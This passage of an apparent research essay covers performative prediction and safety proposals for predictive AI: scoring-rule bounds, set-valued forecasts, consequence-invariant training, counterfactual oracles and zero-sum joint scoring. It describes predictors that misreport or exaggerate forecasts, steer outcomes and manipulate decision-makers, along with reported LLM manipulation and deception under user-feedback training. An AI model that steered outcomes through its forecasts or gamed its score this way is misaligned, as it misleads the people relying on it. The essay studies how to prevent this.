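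Oesterheld and colleagues prove bounds that follow the same pattern. If the slope of the response curve never exceeds L in size, a forecaster maximizing this score can misreport the probability of a yes-or-no event by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the forecast can differ from the self-consistent answer by at most L/(2(1 − L)). For the original newsletter, these limits are 0.3 and 0.75, and the actual figures are 0.1 and 0.25. In their simulations, the worst cases reached the bounds exactly for slopes up to 0.5. The proofs assume that the curve and the scoring rule are differentiable, and that the forecaster knows the curve and aims for the highest expected score. A forecaster unaware of its influence has no reason to misreport.

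Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. The logarithmic score, the usual objective in training language models, gives an infinite penalty for calling an event certain when it then doesn't happen. On the newsletter's curve, the forecast that scores best is about 0.95, and publishing it makes a shortage about 87% likely. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability can make the misreport as small as one likes. But to keep the newsletter within one percentage point of the truth, such a rule must penalize a small error near 2/3 about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2, so a model trained on it would learn little about forecasting even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule that limits the misreport this tightly has stakes that vary exponentially.

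With three or more outcomes, no rule achieves this. A forecaster can then shift probability between outcomes along a line on which honest forecasts would all score the same, and for some response curves the shift raises the forecaster's score by making the event more predictable. The smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence. In simulations of squared-error forecasts for events with five outcomes, using 948 random linear response functions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

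These results concern a predictor rewarded for its score after publication. Even without that reward, a predictor that reports only self-consistent answers may have more than one to report.

### Three true forecasts for one startup

Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would come true if announced, but 0.8 is unstable. If the AI announced slightly less than 0.8 and then refitted, its forecasts would drift down to 0.1, and if it announced slightly more, they would drift up to 0.9.

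Accuracy doesn't settle which number to report. Each forecast is exactly right once announced, so each would be perfectly calibrated over many similar startups. The expected squared errors are 0.09 for 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.9. The error is larger for 0.8 only because an event with that probability is harder to predict, and it is the same for 0.1 and 0.9. Allowing forecasts that aren't self-consistent still leaves a tie. On Heitzig's curve, announcing 0 gives the startup a 5% chance and announcing 1 gives it a 95% chance, so both have an expected squared error of 0.05.

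More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when several answers are self-consistent, the one with the best score is always at an extreme, which for a yes-or-no event means the lowest or highest of them. A predictor trained for its score would be rewarded for favouring one future over another, even if it never published a false number.

Refitting picks either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it starts. If an engineer happened to start it at 0.5, the founder would get 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than choosing by score, since the result depends on an accident instead of a goal. But a startup shouldn't fail because of an accidental starting point, and an engineer who knew about the two outcomes could choose that point on purpose.

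Suppose a founder asks a predictive AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and the published answer will affect the outcome. If the AI reports 0.9, the startup will probably succeed, and if it reports 0.1, the startup will probably fail. Nothing in her question favours either answer, so how the AI chooses between them largely determines what happens to her company. Choosing among self-consistent answers therefore looks like acting, even though the AI only outputs a correct probability.

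A sequence of such choices can steer events. In an example from the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the released forecast of an upward move is between 0.25 and 0.75, the chance of that move equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. Suppose a predictor says 0.75 whenever the number is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Starting from 0, the number would reach 10 in about 20 steps on average and then stay nearby. Each forecast would be correct, so checking the predictor's accuracy would reveal no problem. In the paper, the example illustrates consequence-invariance, a condition on training that is meant to leave a predictor with no reason to prefer 10 to −10.

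### The demand for a unique answer

In their 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that even a purely predictive AI might be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. They called it critical that each question have only one valid probability, because a goal-seeking process hidden inside the network could exploit any freedom to choose.

Probability theory supplies a unique answer to most questions. The probability of y given x is

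P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

and the prior and the data fix both numbers on the right. The exception is a question whose premise is impossible. If the chemist asks how likely the trial is to succeed supposing that compound C both dissolves in water and does not, the formula gives 0/0. Any answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, so training doesn't determine what the network will say.

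Premises that are merely very unlikely cause a similar problem. Suppose the true values are 4 in ten billion for P(x and y) and 10 in ten billion for P(x), so the right answer is 0.4. If the network's estimate of the first is off by 1 in ten billion, its answer becomes 0.3 or 0.5. The 2025 proposal therefore has the guardrail reject questions with impossible premises, and allows it to reject those whose premises fall below a small probability, especially if harm could result. Another of the proposal's safeguards is to ask about a world where the AI's answer has no effect, but the guardrail could reject that question because the data may show that no such world is possible.

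Even when a question's premise is possible, having a unique probability for each question doesn't determine what the system should publish. Suppose the probability of success is 0.1 if the AI announces 0.1, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9. Both announcements are then self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper and leave the choice of which answer to release to the scaffold.

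### Choosing by written criteria

The 2026 design states self-consistency as a condition on the released value q:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

For each candidate q, the predictor estimates how likely the startup is to succeed if the scaffold releases q. The scaffold keeps the candidates for which the estimate equals q, then selects one using explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues mention "safer tie-breaking" as an example, which means preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm. Heitzig lists measures of calibration and the size of any remaining mismatch as further criteria from their design.

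Neither of those two would help the founder, because all three candidates are calibrated and have a mismatch of zero. The decision therefore rests on predicted harm, and the result depends on what the designers count as harm. If the harm is that the startup fails, its probability is 0.9 after an announcement of 0.1 and 0.1 after an announcement of 0.9, so the scaffold should announce 0.9. But suppose the harm is investors' losses, and investors put in $50,000 after an announcement of 0.1 and $1 million after an announcement of 0.9. Their expected losses are then $45,000 and $100,000, so the scaffold should announce 0.1.

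In other cases the criterion gives a clear answer. If 0.1 and 0.9 were both self-consistent forecasts of a bank run, hardly anyone would object to a scaffold that published 0.1. The answer is also clear for the supplier who reacts only at 0.5. Under a rule that put harm before mismatch, the newsletter would print 0.50 and prevent most shortages, but it would know that the number was 0.40 too high. A scaffold that is allowed to do this is steering its readers' behavior, however good its reasons, and readers who found out would trust its next forecast less.

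The advantage of written criteria is that the decision is made in program code, where an auditor can find it, rather than in the weights of a neural network. An auditor can read that the scaffold ranks less harmful outcomes higher, rerun the calculation for the startup, and object to the definition of harm. But the system still compares futures and brings about the one that best meets its criteria, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by acting on a goal.

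### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes to remove the comparison. The AI would report a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a rule fixed in advance would determine the set. Let f(C) now be the chance of success if the AI announces the set C. Announcing a set with one member has the same effect as announcing that number, so f({0.9}) = 0.9.

Requiring only that f(C) be a member of C, so that what happens is among the values announced, is too weak. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement, though the founder learns nothing from it. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} also meet it and have no members in common, so no smallest qualifying set lies inside both, and someone would have to choose between them. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the set down. An investor who hears "0.1 or 0.9" may decide to believe 0.9 and invest accordingly.

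Heitzig therefore requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any narrower answer that a reader might extract from C. The condition requires that, whatever part of the announcement readers adopt, the resulting probability is in the announced set. Every value in the set must also result from some such reading. The empty set counts as a possible reading and corresponds to getting no answer, in which case the startup's chance in the example is 0.4.

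To find the smallest set that satisfies the condition, one starts with nothing and adds what each reading would produce:

1. The only reading of an empty answer is no answer, which gives 0.40.
2. Someone might now adopt 0.40 as the forecast. Announcing 0.40 discourages investors and gives 0.31.
3. The readings of {0.31, 0.40} include 0.31 alone, which gives 0.23, and the pair together, which gives 0.27.

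The process continues with every subset of the values found so far. Adding values to a set can add readings but never remove any, so the results can only accumulate. For such operations, a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. The values may approach a limit such as 0.1 without reaching it, so Heitzig also includes the limits.

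On a fine grid of probabilities, the smallest set for the startup contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts at 0.4, below the tipping point of 0.8, and so never reaches the hopeful forecasts.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, which starts with 0.4 and all three self-consistent numbers and then adds readings in the same way. This produces the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Readers can tell from this interval that the startup could go either way, which they cannot tell from the smallest set.

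### What the set costs

The even-handed answer is honest but barely informative. On Heitzig's assumptions, ambiguity unsettles the founder and moves the result back towards 0.4. One can use the same assumptions to compare how each possible announcement affects her chances.

| Announcement | Chance that the startup succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% |
| Smallest set | 22% |
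| Even-handed interval, 0.10 to 0.90 | 41% |

Announcing the even-handed interval has almost the same effect as saying nothing, but announcing the smallest set cuts her chances nearly in half. This happens even though the rule that produced the set isn't based on any view about whether startups should succeed.

A set can also be vaguer than necessary. Heitzig considers an AI that may report only intervals, assuming that f(p) is continuous and never falls as p rises, and that announcing a range never produces a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig proves that the smallest answer is then the interval between the chance without a forecast and the self-consistent number that refitting would reach from there. Suppose the reagent has a 0.5 chance of running out when the newsletter prints nothing. The newsletter would then print "0.5 to 0.75", although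 0.75, the only self-consistent number, would have been exactly right. Heitzig guarantees a single number only for questions the forecast does not influence.

The interval can also change abruptly. If the startup's chance without a forecast were 0.79 and Heitzig's conditions held, the interval would be 0.1 to 0.79. If the chance were 0.81, it would be 0.81 to 0.9. Investors would read a warning or an endorsement depending on a two-point difference in an estimate that nobody can check after the forecast is out.

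Calculating a general set takes a lot of computing, because the number of readings can double with each value added. Successive stages can contain up to 1, 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 values. Restricting answers to intervals makes the calculation much easier, and under the same conditions it reduces to repeated refitting. Heitzig also gives a version that uses a finite grid and is guaranteed to finish. It rounds outwards to avoid overstating the precision of the result.

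Obtaining f(C) is a harder problem, because the predictor has to estimate what would happen after every possible announcement, including thousands of odd sets that nobody would publish. An outcome follows only the set that the AI announces, so experience can correct only one of these estimates at a time. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

Sets seem better suited to guardrails than to founders. If the estimated probability of harm from an action is a range, a guardrail can compare the top of the range with its limit and allow the action, withhold it or refer it to a person. A wider range makes the guardrail stricter, and this effect doesn't depend on the range inspiring or discouraging anyone.

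### Who makes the choice

When the answer is a set, the AI doesn't pick 0.1 or 0.9 for the founder. Heitzig's rule also treats success and failure alike, since swapping them would turn every probability p in the answer into 1 − p. So the system has no choice left to make within a given case.

But someone had to write the rule, which meant choosing between the smallest set and the even-handed one. Heitzig describes this choice as a real modelling decision, and on the figures above it changes the founder's chances from 22% to 41%. The smallest set also gives a special role to what would happen without a forecast, so where people start out pessimistic, it will tend to include the pessimistic outcome and leave out the hopeful one. Someone who knows this can write the rule to favour the status quo in thousands of cases without looking at any of them.

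The choice therefore moves from the predictor to whoever writes the rule. I think this is better on balance, because someone who writes the rule before seeing the question can't tailor it to one founder. Critics can also read the rule, test it on invented cases and hold its author responsible, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a network's weights. The same is true of a scaffold that prefers less harm. Heitzig's rule leaves less room for judgment, but the harm criterion at least takes account of what happens to people.

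Neither rule controls the estimates it depends on. On Heitzig's curve, the startup's chance of success exceeds the announced number by less than half a percentage point everywhere between 0.8 and 0.9. If the predictor underestimated the response by half a point, its estimated curve would no longer meet the diagonal at 0.8 and 0.9, which would leave about 0.09 as the only answer. The top of the even-handed interval would fall from 0.9 to about 0.4. Leaving out one hypothesis about the liver moved the forecast for compound C by nine points, so an error of half a point would be easy to make and hard to notice. The founder would receive a discouraging answer under either rule, and anyone checking the scaffold's records would find that it had applied the rule correctly.

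## Keeping the effects of release out of training and out of the question

So far, released forecasts have mostly changed the world, not the predictor. But developers can also use the outcomes to change the predictor. Suppose the chemist reads that a trial of compound C has a 0.65 chance of success, runs it, and finds that the drug works. The developers could use this result to score the forecast and adjust the network's weights. They could compare several saved versions of the network (checkpoints) and keep the one whose released forecasts turned out best. They could also add the trial to the data for the next model. In each case, training can favour a predictor partly for what its outputs caused, although nobody meant to reward influence.

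### Incentives that stay hidden until the training method changes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem with small experiments. Their main example is a news service whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The service can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second an auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own data. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

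In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is hidden if the training method would not teach that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. A developer can therefore reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training method, without changing how the learner is scored.

To demonstrate this, the researchers built a simple prediction problem. At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number at every step raises its expected error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error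 on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25.

Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. At each step it reduces the current error, which always falls as the first prediction moves towards zero. The benefit of a high prediction comes one step later, and the method does not connect that benefit to the prediction that caused it.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss function had not changed, but this method could produce high rates of failure. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 had a lower error by the time of the comparison, so the procedure copied it. Developers do much the same thing when they keep the checkpoint with the best record after release.

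In a second test, a learner played repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting gave a higher reward in the current round, while cooperating helped the learner in the next one. The researchers set the learner to value only the current reward, so it should always have defected. But it sometimes learned to cooperate, both under population-based training and under Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The setting was therefore not enough to make the learner ignore future rewards.

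Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that none stays long enough to benefit from a change it made. This worked in both small tests but not in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it shows only that the training method affects the amount of drift, not how much drift real services cause.

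*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) later reported a related effect in language models, with training on user feedback significantly increasing problematic behaviour, including in Google's Gemma-2 models. The incentive was obvious in this case because the people whom the model could influence also supplied its reward. The result doesn't show whether choosing among versions of a language model would be enough to produce the same behaviour when the reward is neutral, as it was in the number-prediction test.

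### The rule of consequence-invariance

LawZero proposes keeping the consequences of released answers out of training. Bengio and colleagues (2026) give an informal rule that no part of training may favour or penalize a predictor because of what its released answers caused, are expected to cause or ought to cause. The rule covers the objective, the weight updates and the choice of checkpoint. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise say that each update should be the same regardless of what anyone wants the predictions to bring about. They say this rules out both standard reinforcement learning and planning methods that optimize for expected future performance.

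The rule still allows training on questions about consequences. A predictor can learn that publishing a shortage forecast makes a shortage more likely, and training can penalize it for giving the wrong probability. But the rule forbids penalizing it because shortages are bad, or rewarding it because a shortage that is sure to happen is easy to forecast. Developers also have to choose checkpoints by measures computed from the fixed dataset. This rules out the kind of selection that caused the trouble in Krueger's experiments.

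An auditor could look for violations of this rule in the training code. Bengio and colleagues also use symmetry to define what a lack of preference would mean in the predictor's answers. A consequence shuffle, written σ, rearranges all possible worlds so that each is matched with a world that has the same past, and every event is matched with an event of the same prior probability. If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, one such shuffle swaps every world in which it lands heads with an otherwise equivalent world in which it lands tails.

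A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle and every question,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σy is the statement that y becomes after the shuffle. For the coin, this means that the predictor must give heads and tails the same probability.

The exact posterior has this property because it depends only on the prior probabilities and the data, which lie in the past, and a shuffle affects neither. But a predictor can have the property without being accurate, for example by answering 0.3 to every question. A network with random starting weights would almost certainly lack it, because its errors would differ between heads and tails.

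For this reason, the formal requirement applies to training. If ν is the probability that training turns one predictor into another, then

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Training must be as likely to turn predictor A into predictor B as it is to turn A's mirror image into B's mirror image. The objective must also give a predictor and its mirror image the same score.

Suppose two predictors, A and B, are equally accurate, but the objective gives A the better score because its forecasts lead to heads more often. After the shuffle, A's mirror image leads to tails more often, so it would get the worse score. The requirement excludes this preference for heads because it forbids the objective from treating the pair differently after the shuffle. Bengio and colleagues give this argument for one standard type of violation and leave the exact relationship between the informal and formal rules to future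 work.

### Which kinds of steering the symmetry excludes

In the random walk from the previous section, any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the predictor gives for an upward move becomes correct, so the predictor can steer the number to 10 without ever being wrong.

One consequence shuffle swaps up and down everywhere, so that a position z becomes −z. It preserves the prior as long as the prior gives all possible released forecasts the same probability. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

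Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

so its forecasts at 5 and −5 must add up to 1, and its forecast at 0 must be 0.5.

| Where the forecasts steer the number | Forecast of "up" at −5 | At 0 | At 5 | Allowed by the mirror symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| To 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes |
| To 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |

The symmetry excludes steering to 10 because the predictor would have to steer equally hard towards −10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't exclude steering to 0, which is its own mirror image. The same equation also allows the predictor in the last row, which drives the number to one extreme or the other at random. This predictor scores better than one that always outputs 0.5, because its expected squared error is about 0.19 per step instead of 0.25. So a predictor could favour more predictable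 futures and still pass this test, as long as it favoured them evenly on both sides. Other symmetries of the same world might exclude such a predictor.

More symmetries give more protection. In a second example from the paper, the number moves around a circle, like the hour on a clock, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position. A consequence-invariant predictor can't tell the hours apart, so it has to make the same forecast at every hour and can't steer towards any of them. This symmetry alone would still let the predictor push the number steadily clockwise.

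Symmetries like these are much harder to find outside such simple worlds. A startup's success and its failure have different causes and effects, and a reasonable prior will usually give them different probabilities, so no shuffle swaps one for the other. The definition also places no constraint on a future event that the past has already determined. Bengio and colleagues add that the protection depends on how many of the symmetries the predictor's questions can express, but they don't analyse this. They also say the predictor is neutral only to the extent that its prior is even. If the prior already favoured the hopeful forecast for the startup, a predictor that favoured it too would count as neutral.

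They accept that the formal property is hard to test from a predictor's answers, and hope to design an objective that has it by definition. Until someone does, the informal rule provides most of the practical protection, because people can check whether training code uses the consequences of releases. The formal property is more useful for showing what the informal rule might miss.

### Treating a release as an intervention

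Questions can also be about the predictor's own releases, such as how likely a trial is if the system publishes 0.9 for "compound C blocks the receptor". The predictor must learn to treat the published value as an intervention, which can change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this by creating artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

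When training simulates the effects of a release, the rule also forbids any learning signal from flowing back through the released value. For example, the trade newsletter's expected squared error is 0.3 − 0.2p² when it prints p. At the self-consistent forecast of 0.75, the slope of this error is −0.3, so printing a higher number would reduce the error. Training that followed this slope would push the forecast above 0.75 and make it false.

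If the program treats f(p), the chance of a shortage, as a fixed number when it calculates the slope, the slope is 2(p − f(p)). This is zero at 0.75, so training does not change the honest forecast. Training raises a forecast of 0.3 and lowers a forecast of 0.9. Both methods use the same measure of error, but the second does not reward the forecast for its effect on buyers.

Bengio and colleagues propose a similar barrier between beliefs about the past and predictions about the future. One part of the objective would fit explanations to the data, and another would train predictions about the future while holding those explanations fixed. Without the barrier, training might lower the predictor's estimate of compound C's toxicity because the lower estimate made a later forecast easier. They haven't yet shown that this arrangement meets the formal requirement.

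Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that training should use only questions that specify the system's answer in advance, such as how likely an event would be if the system answered 0.2, or 0.6, so that the network has no answer of its own to choose. They note that evaluating such questions accurately remains an open problem, and outcomes can help evaluate only the question about the answer the system actually released.

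### An oracle that gets a score only when nobody reads its answer

An earlier proposal uses outcomes to score an answer only when the answer could not have affected them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines an oracle as an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. It makes the very pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, chooses answers to maximize its reward, and could get the highest possible reward by giving an answer that persuades people to let it out of its confinement.

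Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle. After it produces an answer, a random process occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the erased answer. In all other cases, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the process erased the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. A manipulative answer earns nothing when people read it, and when nobody reads it, it has nobody to manipulate. The best-scoring answer is the expected value of F in a world where the answer goes unread.

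Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the program erased the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and customers saw the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from the erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones.

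Consider a company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a prediction.

| Published prediction | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle predicts a profit of 6. Publishing that prediction raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the published prediction is 23% too low. The only prediction that would come true is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p. By the paper's formula, the average squared error of the published predictions across all 26 companies settles at about 19.

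The design also has practical drawbacks. If the question is whether a drug works, the laboratory must run the trial even when the forecast is erased, or the automated system will have no result to check the forecast against. People can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, since erasing one answer in a hundred produces only 100 scores from 10,000 questions.

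Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design for questions that people can settle only by acting on the answer. It restricts the oracle to a short list of answers considered safe. For example, a funder choosing among several research projects could back the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. But this design does give the oracle credit for effects that people produce by reading its answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using it where naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely.

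### The world in which someone reads the answer

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Someone who has read the answer to their question can't coherently suppose that they never learned it. An investor deciding whether to buy shares in the company wants to know what its profit will be after everyone has seen the prediction, and she can't learn that from the answer 6.

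The gap widens if the question also includes the premise that the predictor doesn't exist. In that world, its electricity goes to other users, its chips are in other machines and its staff have other jobs. These differences may hardly matter for a question about a drug trial, but they could affect the answer to one about the chip industry.

The objection is strongest where readers' reactions affect the outcome. Where they don't, as with the chemistry of compound C, the answer is the same in both worlds. And for some questions, people need to know what happens in the unread world. A driver wants a collision alarm to warn her of what will happen if she doesn't brake. If the alarm's prediction assumed that she would brake when it sounded, it would predict no collision and stay silent, and she would crash. Similarly, a doctor deciding whether to arrange a follow-up visit needs to know how likely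 the patient is to return to hospital without one.

In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold can set the released answer to "no prediction" or to a number and compare the results. For the company, it would predict a profit of 6 if it publishes nothing and 10.5 if it publishes 10.5. This comparison is useful to the investor, but it brings back the problem of choosing which forecast to publish when several are self-consistent. It also depends on estimates of how people would respond, whereas the counterfactual oracle can learn from what actually happened after each erasure.

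### Predictors that compete with each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lets scores depend on what happens after people read the forecasts, and tries to cancel out the benefit of influencing those readers. Hudson first asks for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. Suppose a laboratory can fund a trial of compound C or compound D, and will choose the one more likely to succeed. The true chances of success are 0.5 for C and 0.25 for D. Each forecast assumes the laboratory has chosen a particular trial, so the choice can't make the forecast wrong.

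However, a single predictor could still manipulate the choice. Suppose its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports its true forecasts, the laboratory funds C and the expected score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If it reports only a 0.2 chance of success for C, the laboratory funds D and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56, because D's outcome is easier to predict than C's. Nobody discovers the false forecast, since the trial of C never takes place. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this manipulation when there is one predictor and the reader always takes the option that looks best.

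Hudson adds a second predictor and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. If both make the same forecasts, both get zero. Suppose both forecast 0.2 for C, and then one switches to the true figure of 0.5. The laboratory averages their forecasts, which gives 0.35 for C and 0.25 for D, so it funds C. The accurate predictor's expected score is −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so it gains about 0.22 by reporting the true figure. Steering the laboratory towards D no longer helps a predictor, because a trial that is easier to predict would raise both scores by the same amount.

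Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, the laboratory will choose the better trial and receive an accurate forecast for it in any equilibrium, where neither predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts alone. Their forecasts for the rejected trial can still be somewhat inaccurate. A further theorem shows that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others, so developers are unlikely to get this kind of honesty by accident. The method also works for long lists of options. A user can split the list in half, ask which half leads to a better choice, and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

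Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. To encourage manipulation, Hudson let the training signal pass through the predictions' effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decisions kept getting better.

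The proofs assume that the predictors know the same things. Suppose instead that the rival in the laboratory example knows nothing and reports 0.5 for everything. Its score is then always −0.69, so subtracting it doesn't change the informed predictor's incentives. If the informed predictor reports 0.2 for C and 0.25 for D, the averages are 0.35 and 0.375. The laboratory therefore funds D, and the informed predictor gains 0.13 by misleading it.

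Using two versions of the same model reduces this problem. Hudson produced slightly different forecasts from one network by randomly switching off parts of it, and zero-sum training still worked. But two versions of a model will share most of its mistakes, so if both underrate compound C for the same reason, neither can correct the other.

Hudson's method conflicts with LawZero's informal rule because it trains on scores based on what happens after a release. LawZero's approach doesn't need a well-matched rival predictor, but it excludes the most direct evidence about whether published forecasts are accurate.

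### From training without influence to release

Keeping the effects of release out of training doesn't guarantee that a predictor will behave the same way once its answers can affect outcomes. Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data might try to influence outcomes if released into a setting where it knows it can. Historical data may not distinguish a network that reports probabilities from one that reports whatever number it predicts will score best, because the two could agree on every historical question. On the newsletter's shortage question, the first would report 0.75 and the second would report 1.

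Bengio and colleagues reply that their training includes questions about the effects of releases, so a network that answers those questions wrongly has a higher loss. They add that the scaffold supplies the candidate answers and chooses what to publish, which leaves the network fewer choices to exploit. They also require that each future event depend on a causal mechanism that has operated in the past. The predictor can then learn from records of how buyers responded to earlier shortage forecasts and predict how they will respond to its own.

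These replies are more convincing for familiar kinds of forecast than for new ones. Buyers have read many trade newsletters, but nobody has a record of how people respond to a predictor that everyone consults and trusts more than any expert. The network might also learn to give honest answers in the artificial training situations but not elsewhere.

A second experiment by Hudson suggests that developers could correct the problem if they found it. Hudson retrained models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Cutting the learning signal that passed through the decision reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum scoring with two slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and further, possibly because it led the decision-maker to try more of the actions. Training the models on historical data beforehand made no major difference. These results are encouraging, but the models had only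 eight actions to predict, and Hudson knew the true probabilities and could measure the manipulation directly.

### From one training run to the next

LawZero's rule applies to a single training run on a fixed dataset. If the chemist publishes the results of her trial, they can enter a larger dataset for a later run. By then the trial is in the past, and consequence shuffles leave the past unchanged. The symmetry therefore can't reveal that an earlier predictor helped decide which trials took place. If that predictor gave compound C too low a chance and the laboratory cancelled the trial, the next predictor would have no trial result to correct the mistake.

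Bengio and colleagues reply that the earlier predictor gained nothing from this, because its training had already ended. That removes a reason for a predictor to shape future data, although the data may still be misleading. Their method of labelling sources also helps, because the next dataset would record that a certain system gave compound C a 0.65 chance on a certain date. The next predictor could then treat this as a claim by that system and not as a fact about the compound.

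Ordinary language models learn from text without such labels, and more and more of that text comes from other models. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studied what happens when models repeatedly train on generated text. The results depended heavily on the human data, and a political leaning in that data could become stronger, become weaker or reverse. The properties of text from one part of the internet, such as Reddit, had little influence on what the models generated for another. Developers therefore can't assume that a loop between models will amplify a bias, or that what they measure in one area will hold in others.

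Some systems include the loop by design. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes language models that influence which prompts and responses are produced and kept for their own further training. It treats performative stability, where retraining no longer changes the model, as a sensible target. Stability would show that the loop had settled, but a stable model can still influence the outcomes it predicts, as the bank's stable model did when the bank raised interest rates for weak applicants.

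Developers' choices can restore the loop even if the data are clean. Suppose a company trains ten predictors, each of which fully complies with LawZero's rule. It releases all ten to different customers, keeps the two with the best records, and bases the next ten on their settings. No training run has used the consequences of a release, but the company is doing a slow version of population-based training by hand. Hudson lists economic competition as another way this could happen, since customers may abandon companies whose forecasts don't come true.

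A few rounds of such selection are unlikely to produce a predictor that pursues a complicated plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that very few of the predictors training might produce would make them. Choosing two out of ten does little to find one of those few. But selection could easily strengthen a simple trait. In Krueger's first test, the learner only had to move one number above 0.5. A tendency to exaggerate would be almost as simple, and it improved the score in the newsletter and bank examples.

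The company could avoid this by using the counterfactual oracle's method of withholding a random share of answers. It would wait for the outcomes and compare the ten predictors only on the answers that nobody had read. An exaggerated forecast would then count against the predictor that made it. The company would have to withhold enough answers to tell good predictors from lucky ones, and some of those answers would have been useful to customers. It would also need to keep sales figures and customer satisfaction out of the decision, which may be the hardest part for a business.

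## Whether the destination settles the question of agency

Selection after release can favour an exaggerating predictor even when every training run follows LawZero's rule. A sample that never leaves the system seems to avoid this problem, since nobody can reward what nobody sees. The argument that using such a sample is not an action has three premises:

1. To act, a system must affect the world.
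2. A sample used internally can affect the world only through the answer that the system releases.
3. The data fix that answer, so the system has no choice about it.

If all three hold, a system that releases only an average does not act by sampling. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their 2025 proposal. They define affordances partly as the freedom to choose among outputs, and say that the Scientist AI has very little of this freedom because it must return the best available estimate of a probability.

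### How well the premises hold

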